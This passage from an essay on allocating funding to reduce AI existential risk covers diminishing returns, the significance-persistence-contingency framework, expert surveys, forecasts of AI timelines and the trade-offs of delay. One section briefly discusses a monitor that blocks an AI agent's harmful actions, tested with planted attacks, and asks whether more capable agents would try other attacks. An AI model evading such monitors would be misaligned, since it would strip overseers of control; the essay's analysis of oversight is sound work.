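Researchers would find it hard to do the same for AI safety because they disagree about which results were first-rate. The field may also be too young for the rule to apply. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic at the very start of a field and lower at the end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields but with its square root in new ones. Funding for AI safety has grown perhaps fiftyfold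 since 2017, which would have cut the value of an extra dollar to a fiftieth under logarithmic returns but only to about a seventh under square-root returns.

Some work has constant returns over a wide range. Each additional bed net, for example, protects a child about as well as the last one until most of the children at risk have nets. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, point out that if returns are linear, tractability as defined above rises in proportion to spending and exactly cancels the fall in neglectedness, so how much others spend makes no difference to the value of additional spending. Where a defence is worth little until somebody finishes it, like the border wall described earlier, a shortage of other funders is a reason for caution. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.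 That seems right for bed nets and walls, but it is less convincing for research, where people usually run out of easy problems.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work it would take to find a reliable test for deception by AI models. It might take another $50 million or another $50 billion. Cotton-Barratt deals with this by assuming that each doubling of total spending is equally likely to solve the problem, up to some limit. A funder then has to supply only four figures: annual spending on the problem (R), the yearly benefit of a solution (B), a multiple of the total spent so far (m), and the probability of success by the time spending reaches that multiple (p). An extra dollar is worth about

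(B/R) × p/ln(m).

He applies this method to nuclear fusion, using rough numbers. People spend about $5 billion a year on it, a solution might be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there might be a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. Under these assumptions, each extra dollar is worth about $22 to society.

With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar depends only weakly on the total spending needed for success, which is the hardest input to guess. If success required a million times the spending so far instead of a hundred times, that value would fall from $22 to about $7, a threefold drop for a problem that may be 10,000 times harder. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* builds on this. Importance can vary by many orders of magnitude, so preferring a far less important and more crowded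 problem on grounds of tractability requires a strong belief, such as that the problem is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that there is no feasible way to attack the other problem at all.

Some people believe the last of these about some work on AI. Cotton-Barratt's examples of real exceptions are building a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, and sending people to other stars, which is possible but certainly not soon. Someone who thinks aligning a superintelligence is like either of these can consistently refuse to fund it, no matter how few others fund it.

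To apply the fusion formula to existential risk, we need to change it to measure the chance that a solution arrives in time. A safety method that arrives after the catastrophe is worth nothing, whereas a year's delay in fusion power loses a year's benefit. Under the same assumptions, extra money raises the chance of a timely solution by p/ln(m) times that money's share of total spending on the problem by the deadline.

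Suppose a field has spent $1 billion so far, has a 50 per cent chance of success by the time it has spent $100 billion, and will have spent $10 billion when the danger arrives. An extra $10 million raises the chance of success in time by about 0.011 percentage points. If the field has spent only $2 billion when the danger arrives, the same $10 million raises it by 0.054 points. The effect of extra money therefore depends on total spending by the deadline, which may be much more than spending so far. Cotton-Barratt (2015) reaches a similar conclusion in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* and prefers work on risks that might come early, partly because he expects more people to work on the later ones.

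### Significance, persistence and contingency

The importance of a problem is itself hard to estimate when the benefits may last for centuries. MacAskill and colleagues split the value of a lasting change into three factors:

- Significance is the average value per year that the change adds.
- Persistence is how long the new state of affairs lasts.
- Contingency is the share of that time which would not have happened without the action.

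Suppose campaigners persuade a legislature to require independent audits of AI developers. The audits do 3 units of good a year, and the law lasts 40 years. Without the campaign, the legislature would have passed the same law ten years later and repealed it on the same date. Significance is 3, persistence is 40 and contingency is a quarter, because the campaign added only ten of the 40 years. Multiplying the three gives 30 units of good, whereas leaving out contingency would give 120.

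Significance is the average value over only the extra time that the action adds. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, something is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would be present in only the two middle periods without the action, and is present in all four with it. Persistence is 4, and contingency is a half because the action adds two of the four periods. Significance is 4.5, the average of the values in the first and last periods, and the product of all three is 9.

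When a measure's effects are uncertain, multiplying its average significance by its average persistence can give the wrong expected value. Suppose a reform has an even chance of being minor, adding 1 unit for a single year, or major, adding 10 units a year for 1,000 years, and would never have happened otherwise. Its expected value is about 5,000 units. Multiplying its average significance (5.5) by its average persistence (500.5) gives only about 2,750, because the reform is more significant in the case where it lasts longer. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by calculating significance as the expected change in value divided by the expected change in duration. They also describe a version with a fourth factor, the probability that the state of affairs comes about, which suits measures that slightly raise humanity's chance of survival.

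This framework is most useful for finding differences of many orders of magnitude. An AI regulator that would have been set up two years later anyway has low contingency, however well it is run. A rule on who may own resources in space could persist for as long as humanity does, but it is much harder to say what rule would have been adopted otherwise.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that people spend $200 million a year on a targeted field, such as inspecting AI chips, and that doubling this spending would remove 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. Suppose also that they spend $200 billion a year on a broad field, such as higher education, and that doubling this spending would remove 5 points. Doubling the broad field's spending would remove ten times as much risk, so the broad field looks better on importance and tractability.

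A funder with $10 million would increase spending on the targeted field by 5 per cent. Under logarithmic returns, that is about 0.07 of a doubling and would remove about 0.035 points of risk. The same money would increase spending on the broad field by 0.005 per cent and remove about 0.00036 points. It would therefore remove about 98 times as much risk in the targeted field.

That calculation assumes that both measures help and that the targeted one applies to the situation that arises. An inspection scheme might backfire, for instance by pushing developers towards hidden data centres. If it is 55 per cent likely to help and otherwise does equal harm, its expected effect is 0.55 − 0.45, or a tenth of the original estimate. The scheme may also work only if the leading countries want an agreement. If there is a 20 per cent chance of that, its expected effect falls to 2 per cent of the original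 estimate.

| Adjustment | Targeted (points of risk removed) | Broad (points of risk removed) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.00036 | 98 |
| Targeted measure 55% likely to help | 0.0035 | 0.00036 | 10 |
| Its scenario has a 20% chance | 0.0007 | 0.00036 | 2 |
| Broad measure 60% likely to help | 0.0007 | 0.00007 | 10 |

Two doubts about the targeted measure almost eliminate its seemingly overwhelming advantage. But higher education could also make things worse, for example by training more of the people who build dangerous systems. If higher education is 60 per cent likely to help and otherwise does equal harm, its expected effect also falls to a fifth, and the ratio goes back up to about 10. Applying such doubts to only one of the two measures can therefore produce almost any ratio.

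The estimate is most sensitive to the probability that a measure helps. Raising it from 55 to 60 per cent doubles the value of the targeted measure, the same effect as learning that the field spends half as much as everyone thought. At 50 per cent the measure is worthless, and at 45 per cent the funder should pay to stop it. Few people could tell whether their confidence in a policy is 55 or 60 per cent, and someone persuaded by the argument from unawareness would decline to give either figure.

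The assumption that the harm would be as large as the benefit matters just as much. If the harm were half as large, the targeted measure would keep about a third of its value instead of a tenth. A funder might learn more from estimating how bad the likely failures would be than from making the 55 per cent more precise.

### Splitting up a broad field

The $200 billion has the same weakness as the education total discussed earlier, because most of it has very little to do with AI. A funder with $10 million would pick a particular course, and that course could do far more than the field's average.

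Suppose that $50 million of the $200 billion is spent on courses for officials who will have to regulate AI, and that doubling this would remove 0.05 points of risk, a hundredth of what doubling spending on the whole field would remove. An extra $10 million would increase spending on the courses by a fifth and remove about 0.013 points, 36 times as much as the same amount would remove on average across higher education. After the same adjustments as before, the courses, which are a broad measure, remove about 0.0026 points. This is nearly four times as much as the targeted inspection scheme, whose estimate is still about 0.0007.

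Targeted fields can be split too, since some inspection projects will be far better than others. But splitting a field makes it easy to overestimate what money achieves. If someone splits the $200 million into ten equal parts, each part looks ten times as neglected as the whole, but doubling one part also does only about a tenth as much good. With both changes included, $10 million for one part removes about 0.029 points, slightly less than before. Someone who forgets the second change gets 0.29 points, so the money seems about ten times as effective just because the field was split.

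### Expert estimates of what mitigation achieves

All the effects in this comparison were invented. The obvious way to improve on them is to ask people who study the dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

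The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. Each person rated only the kinds they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant something like more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

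For five of the risks, Saeri and colleagues report enough to compare the average probability of catastrophe in the two cases:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
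| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Without new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, only five, including environmental harm and inequality, were still above 10 per cent, but none fell below 5 per cent.

The largest falls in percentage points were mostly among the largest risks. This may mean that those risks respond best to mitigation, or only that they had further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish the two. Proportional falls help a little, and on that measure competition stands out, because the experts expected ordinary efforts to remove more than half of that risk. The risk from concentration of power fell least, which the experts attributed to factors such as economies of scale and the links between commercial and political power. Saeri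 and colleagues conclude that the remedies lie more with competition policy and labour protections than with developers' safety teams. This modestly favours institutional measures for that risk.

None of these figures can go straight into the worked comparison. A loss of $100 billion is about a tenth of one per cent of the world's yearly output, far short of an existential catastrophe, so a ten-point fall in the probability of such a loss might mean only a tiny fall in existential risk. The experts were also specialists in the risks they rated, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than most. Forecasters in tournaments have given probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a much worse catastrophe, one that kills around 800 million people.

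For a funder, the bigger gap is the lack of a cost estimate. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic measures short, so each expert could imagine a different package, and none had to estimate its cost or say which parts would work. A ten-point fall would be well worth $1 billion but perhaps not $1 trillion.

Todd estimates that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Spread evenly, that is only 0.0001 points per $10 million, less than the broad field achieves in the worked comparison, but the first $10 million should do much more than the last. If all the money went to a field that now spends $200 million, it would pay for about nine doublings. Each doubling would then remove about 0.11 points, and the first $10 million about 0.008, less than a quarter of the 0.035 assumed above. With that figure, the targeted field would start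 out about 22 times better than the broad one instead of 98 times, and would be about twice as good after all three adjustments.

### Three rules for technological fixes

A funder can save effort by first asking whether a technology is the kind that solves problems. The three conditions that Sandberg applied to encryption come from a 2008 *Nature* article by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson. They wanted to know why research has done so much to prevent disease and so little to improve the teaching of reading, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

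Their first rule is that the technology should act directly on the cause of the problem. A vaccine does this, so it works even in a badly run health system, whereas a reading method depends on the teacher, the pupil and the school. The second rule is that people should be able to judge the results without much argument. Vaccines meet this rule too, which helps doctors, parents, insurers and regulators act together even when some people oppose vaccines on principle. The third rule is that there should already be a technical core to improve. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with folk wisdom and trial and error, and researchers have been improving it since.

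These rules can be applied to a monitor that checks each action an AI agent is about to take and blocks the harmful ones. The monitor meets the first rule fairly well because it stops the harmful action directly, but it leaves the agent's goals unchanged, and staff still have to keep it running and respond to its alarms. For the second rule, researchers can plant attacks and count how many the monitor catches and how many harmless actions it blocks. People would accept those counts readily enough, though they may disagree about whether the planted attacks resemble what a more capable agent would try. The third rule is the easiest to meet because companies have been monitoring their computer networks for decades. The monitor is therefore much closer to a vaccine than to a reading method, though it depends more on the people around it than a vaccine does.

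Most broad measures fail the first rule. Training officials, for example, works only through what those officials later do, and Sarewitz and Nelson think progress is much harder when knowledge has to work through training, incentives and organisations. They advise treating research that fails the rules as exploration, which may well fail or succeed only in the long term, but they don't rule out funding it. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) similarly propose using the rules to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing among them. The rules help to predict whether research will solve a problem soon, but a speculative project in alignment theory could fail all three and still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough.

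Sandberg adds that it is often a good sign if a protective technology is unglamorous. Other funders are more likely to have overlooked it.

### A procedure for comparing measures

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and is considering the monitor. It can start by listing the steps in the causal chain from the grant to the outcome. Researchers must build a monitor that works against capable agents, leading developers must adopt it, and their staff must act on its alarms in time. The foundation might give these steps probabilities of 60, 40 and 70 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed. The chance that all three succeed is then about 17 per cent.

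Adoption is the weakest step. A monitor slows agents down and sometimes blocks useful work, so a developer that uses it may fall behind one that doesn't. The experts in the Delphi study put most of the responsibility for nearly all the risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments and regulators, and Saeri and colleagues observe that competition gives those developers a reason not to act. The foundation could spend part of the grant on making the monitor cheaper to run and easier to install. If that raised the chance of adoption from 40 to 60 per cent but made the monitor slightly worse, with a 55 per cent chance of working, the whole chain would have a 23 per cent chance of success. Spending the same money on a better monitor might well achieve less.

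Next, the foundation has to estimate what would happen without the grant. Developers also want reliable agents and might build a similar monitor a year later, in which case the grant adds one year of protection. If a monitor in use everywhere would remove 1 point of risk, spread evenly over ten years, one year of it would remove 0.1 points. Multiplying by the 23 per cent chance of success gives an expected reduction of 0.023 points.

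The money developers save by not building their own monitor also has some value. Cotton-Barratt suggests counting it at a discount, perhaps 80 cents on the dollar, because other people may use it less well. He thinks this will rarely change an estimate by more than a factor of two.

Next, the foundation should account for the chance that the monitor does harm. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a side effect, such as false confidence among developers, makes the monitor as harmful as it would otherwise be helpful, the expected effect falls from 0.023 to about 0.009 points. It should get this probability from people who don't already like the project. If none of them puts the chance of benefit above half, there is no point in going further, because a larger effect would only mean more expected harm.

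A comparison is useful only at this stage. The foundation needs to put the alternative, courses for officials, through the same steps, with the same outcome in mind and the same willingness to believe that it could backfire. The courses came out at 0.0026 points for $10 million, assuming that nobody else would have paid for them, so the monitor looks about three and a half times better.

That isn't a large difference for this kind of estimate. Cotton-Barratt expects the simplifying assumptions in his model to introduce errors of up to a factor of two or three, even if the inputs are correct. A hundredfold difference would probably outweigh such errors, but a difference of three and a half times might not. The foundation could reasonably fund some of each, or it could first spend $100,000 asking developers whether they would install the monitor and what would stop them. If the chance of adoption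 turned out to be 10 per cent instead of 60, the monitor would remove only about 0.0015 points, and the courses would be the better choice.

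## How the time left before transformative AI changes the choice

The foundation's comparison included little about how long each measure takes to work. This delay matters because a measure cannot influence events that happen before it takes effect. How much it matters depends on the length of the delay and on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters' estimates of that date differ by decades.

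### Allowing for lag

A simple way to allow for lag is to multiply a measure's value by the probability that the transition comes after the lag has passed. Suppose a technical project needs two years and an education programme needs fifteen, but for the same money the programme would do four times as much good if it finished in time. An illustrative fast forecast gives a 60 per cent chance that the transition is more than two years away and a 5 per cent chance that it is more than fifteen years away. An illustrative slow forecast gives 98 and 70 per cent.

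| Measure | Value if in time | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year technical project | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Fifteen-year education programme | 4 | 0.20 | 2.80 |

The project is worth three times as much as the programme under the fast forecast and about a third as much under the slow one.

The rule counts no benefit from a measure until its full lag has passed, which undervalues the schools programme. The oldest pupils finish first, so some of the benefit arrives earlier. Suppose a fifth of it arrives every three years. If the fast forecast gives chances of 45, 25, 15, 8 and 5 per cent that the transition comes after each of those five dates, then on average about 20 per cent of the benefit arrives in time, instead of 5 per cent. The programme is then worth about 0.8 units, more than the technical project. A funder should find out when a programme's first useful results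 will appear before arguing about forecasts.

The deadline also depends on the measure. A safer training method has to be ready before a developer trains the model, while a rule about who owns resources in space could still be useful if adopted years later. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several dates that people confuse, including when AI takes over AI research, when it has some visible effect on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For most measures, the date that matters is the point of no return, which could pass before the public notices much change.

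### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI could replace a company's human researchers. AI Impacts asked 1,580 published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

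| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
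| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | More than half of the expert panel agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two AI Impacts dates, one for tasks and one for occupations, are 56 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The survey reports that the reason for such a large gap is unknown. A funder could therefore get a slow forecast or a very slow one from the same people, depending on which question the funder chose. The panel's date may be later than the arrival of AGI, because experts might take years to agree that AGI exists. A measure that has to work before then would have less time than the date suggests.

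All these dates have been getting earlier. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 by the end of 2024. In 2022, McAleese found that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2041. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved even faster. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, an AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers, at mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, still gave the harder milestone of replacing the researchers only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

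The team changed its mind mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In Kokotajlo's model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 per cent.

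This is serious evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolation methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But most of those methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

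Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data about OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He looks at the length of the real tasks AI can complete inside those companies, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80 per cent success rate, this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implies. But Lifland and colleagues think the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the same scenario.

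Both could be right, because they measure different things at different companies. AI could double the pace of research by assisting people who break the work into short pieces, while still failing at long, messy tasks on its own. For a funder, the important disagreement is over whether AI that can do the first will soon be able to do the second. METR saw some signs that it might, and no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

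Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, which is a slight reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But 18 months is a short test, and predicting next year's models is different from predicting when AI will transform society. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* judged none of the expert forecasts it reviewed especially reliable. A funder should probably give substantial weight to both the fast forecast and the slow one.

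### Early work and late work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, considers how timing affects the value of different kinds of work. Somebody who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may later find that AI wasn't the most important danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this difficulty nearsightedness, because people see distant dangers less clearly than near ones. He thought it could easily make early research on a specific danger worth less than a tenth as much as later research.

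He also gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Course setting is working out the best direction and changing to it. The longer people go the wrong way, the more effort they waste.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or efficiency that last and need little upkeep. A degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end.
- Growth is using labour now to have more labour later, for example by investing money or recruiting people.
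- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this one, since business examples suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and leave more of the research on specific dangers for later decades. He allowed for some early research if it showed whether a danger was real, or gave the subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. A commenter argued that he still undervalued early research, because somebody has to do the work eventually and researchers learn things by trying that they would never learn by planning.

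Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among leading researchers. His case for growing the movement relies heavily on this long timeline. He thought an hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work, which would take 25 years at 20 per cent growth a year. In two years, the same hour would produce only about 1.4 hours, and the new recruits may still be learning the subject. Twelve years have passed since he wrote, so even on his own dates the balance should have moved towards direct work. If AI researchers replace human ones in 2027, there is hardly time for anything but direct work.

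He wanted to build up money, advocates and political influence for people who already meant to reduce existential risk, and who could apply these resources to whatever turned out to matter. His advice therefore doesn't support broad work in general, such as improving a country's education, because nobody can redirect better-educated citizens in the same way.

### When AI systems do most of the research

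Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The company's overall progress has only about doubled, so making individual tasks much faster doesn't speed up the whole process by the same factor. People also still direct the research, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a situation in which AI systems soon do most of it.

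Nearsightedness then becomes a stronger reason to postpone some technical work. Ord mentioned that later tools might make a problem easier, and an AI system that could do a year's research in a week would be extremely useful. A funder might do better to leave a slow, routine study until such a system is available.

Growth changes too, because recruiting people is no longer the main way to get more labour. Suppose AI systems do the work of 100,000 researchers in the last year before the transition, and developers use 5 per cent of that work for safety. Persuading them to use 6 per cent would add 1,000 researcher-years, as much as 500 people could do in two years. This persuasion is course setting in Ord's sense, but it has to happen before the year begins, and its value depends on someone being able to tell good automated safety research from bad.

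Faster research also shortens some lags but not others. If AI makes a two-year project five times as fast, the project takes about five months, but schooling and legislation take as long as before. A funder who expects a lot of automated research therefore has a reason to start the slow human work now, including rules for how developers use AI researchers, and to postpone technical work that AI could soon do better.

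But some technical work cannot safely wait. Dangerous research may speed up just as much, and people need some safety results before they can trust AI systems to do the rest.

### What a delay would do

Delaying AI gives every measure more time but also exposes people to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two effects using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting a year adds a year of state risk but can reduce a step risk if people use the year to prepare.

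McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. He took the state risks from Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. Ord gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century, and natural pandemics and other natural dangers add a little more. Together these risks come to about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

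The case for waiting centuries is weaker because other technologies bring step risks of their own. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers people may create this century, and gets about 8 per cent, nearly as much as Ord's 10 per cent for AI. As in Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology, delaying AI could mean facing these dangers without a superintelligence's help.

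If that 8 per cent were spread evenly over a century, each year of delay would add about 0.08 points of risk, only a twelfth of what McAleese expects the year to remove. But step risks don't arrive evenly. If a one-year delay let engineered pandemics become possible before transformative AI, it could add their whole risk of about 3 points and cancel the benefit of three years of alignment research. Slowing the other dangerous technologies as well could prevent this. McAleese favours doing so but expects it to be difficult.

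McAleese's weakest number is the one-point fall per year. It amounts to assuming that people will solve the alignment problem in about 50 years, and he has little evidence for that. If progress were a twelfth as fast, the other step risks would cancel the benefit even when spread evenly. A delay could also make AI more dangerous by letting cheap hardware accumulate. More groups, including some with no safety staff, could then afford to build superintelligence. McAleese would rather slow hardware progress too.

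Delaying transformative AI helps some measures more than others. Under the fast forecast used earlier, a three-year delay raises the technical project's chance of being in time from 60 to 100 per cent, but raises the full fifteen-year programme's chance only from 5 to 8 per cent. A pause would have to last a decade or more to save slow broad programmes. Even three years may be hard to get. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown in 2026, and several rivals supported him, but President Trump opposed it.

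### Whether this is an unusually influential time

If people later this century or after it will have better chances to shape the long-run outcome, a donor might do best to save money for them. Philosophers therefore ask whether the present is unusually influential, meaning that an extra unit of effort now changes the far future more than it would at most other times.

The simplest argument against this century being the most influential is that there are so many others. If humanity lasts a million years, there will be 10,000 centuries, and one picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. Many people in the past believed they were living at a turning point, and most were wrong. Later generations will also know more. In 2014 Ord himself thought it quite plausible that there was more existential risk in the twenty-second century than in the twenty-first.

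But this century differs from one picked at random. It comes early, with a long future still to affect, and people have only recently become able to destroy civilisation. If AI could soon fix values or rulers permanently, people living just before that would have far more influence than anyone afterwards. These reasons could easily outweigh a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, though how far depends on how likely such a lock-in is.

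Some people add that we live in a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high but will later fall, as the persistence argument assumes. Since they often expect advanced AI to lower the risk, their claim isn't independent support for the importance of AI.

A donor can usually choose between spending and saving without knowing whether this century is the most influential of all. Money invested at a real return of 5 per cent doubles in about 14 years, so spending it today is better if a dollar now does more than twice as much good as a dollar will then. The possibility that the transition comes first strengthens the case for spending now. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it comes within those 14 years, and money is useless for this purpose afterwards, a saved dollar is worth 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, of a dollar spent now. This assumes that opportunities in 14 years will be just as good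 if the transition hasn't happened, and even then spending today is better.

If the chance is 20 per cent, the saved dollar is worth 1.6 and saving is better. The choice therefore depends much more on the next decade or two than on how this century compares with the other 9,999.

### Dividing effort when the date is uncertain

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A set of measures can meet both demands, which is hard for a single measure to do.

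A funder should average each measure's value across the possible forecasts rather than plan for a date in the middle. With equal confidence in the two forecasts used earlier, the technical project is worth 0.79 units and the education programme 1.5, even if all the programme's benefits arrive in year fifteen. The project becomes the better choice only if the funder is more than about 82 per cent confident in the fast forecast. Short timelines therefore don't rule out slow programmes, but a slow programme has to do much more good than the alternative when it does finish in time. A programme that would do only as much good as the project would be the worse choice under either forecast.

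Diminishing returns are a reason to fund both kinds of work. Suppose all the people working on the problem together have $1 billion and think there is a 40 per cent chance of the fast scenario. If fast work helps only in that scenario, slow work helps only in the other, and returns are logarithmic in each, the best split matches the probabilities, with $400 million for fast work and $600 million for slow. If each doubling of effort does twice as much good in the fast scenario as in the slow one, the share for fast work rises to 57 per cent. Fast work should get still more if it would also be useful in the slow scenario, as a good monitor might be.

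There is some reason to expect each person's safety work to matter more in the fast scenario. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's contribution is a larger part of the total. Another replied that an early researcher only takes the easy discoveries and leaves harder ones for the rest, so the effects cancel out. That may be true in the slow scenario, but in the fast one there won't be many later researchers who could have made the easy discoveries instead.

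An individual donor with $10 million would do more good by finding out which side others underfund and giving it the full amount than by copying this split.

The order of the work matters as well as the amounts. Under the fast forecast, starting the two-year project a year late cuts its chance of being in time from 60 to 45 per cent. Under the slow forecast, starting the fifteen-year programme a year late lowers its chance by perhaps two percentage points out of 70, and by then the funder will know whether the 2027 forecasts were right. This favours starting the two-year project first. Ord's order was the reverse because he assumed there were decades left for direct work. Recruiting is an exception, since a movement growing by 20 per cent a year would lose about a sixth of its later labour by starting a year late.

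A foundation could pay for the technical project now and commit only to the first three years of the education programme, starting with the oldest pupils. If AI systems have not replaced human researchers by the end of 2028, it could pay for the rest of the programme.

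## Common mistakes in choosing broad programmes

Paying for the education programme in stages lets the foundation stop early, but only if it can tell that the programme is failing. This is hard with broad programmes, because a supporter can usually point to another way the programme might still help. Many mistakes come from counting these possibilities in a programme's favour without examining them.

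### Paths that share a step

Suppose a programme could help through ten paths, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on the same event, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that each path then has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Each path still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10 per cent, and adding another ninety paths would hardly change it.

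The expected number of successes is one half in both cases, so a shared step doesn't lower the expected value of a programme whose benefits add up. A shared step matters when one success would be enough, for example if any one of ten warnings could stop a dangerous release. It also matters to a funder who chose the programme because it seemed reliable.

Supporters of forecasting programmes, for example, hope that better forecasts will help governments regulate AI, prepare for pandemics and avoid wars, but each of these benefits requires decision-makers to act on the forecasts. From 2010 to 2020 the American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than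 the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. But one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent. Sixty per cent of the answers concerned bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts, 56 per cent concerned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent concerned ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent thought the difficulty of using or understanding the tools was important. Most of these people had some connection to forecasting, so they may not be typical, but their answers suggest that a better platform would have changed little. In the example above,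 making all ten later steps certain leaves the overall chance at 10 per cent, while raising the chance of the shared step from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the overall chance.

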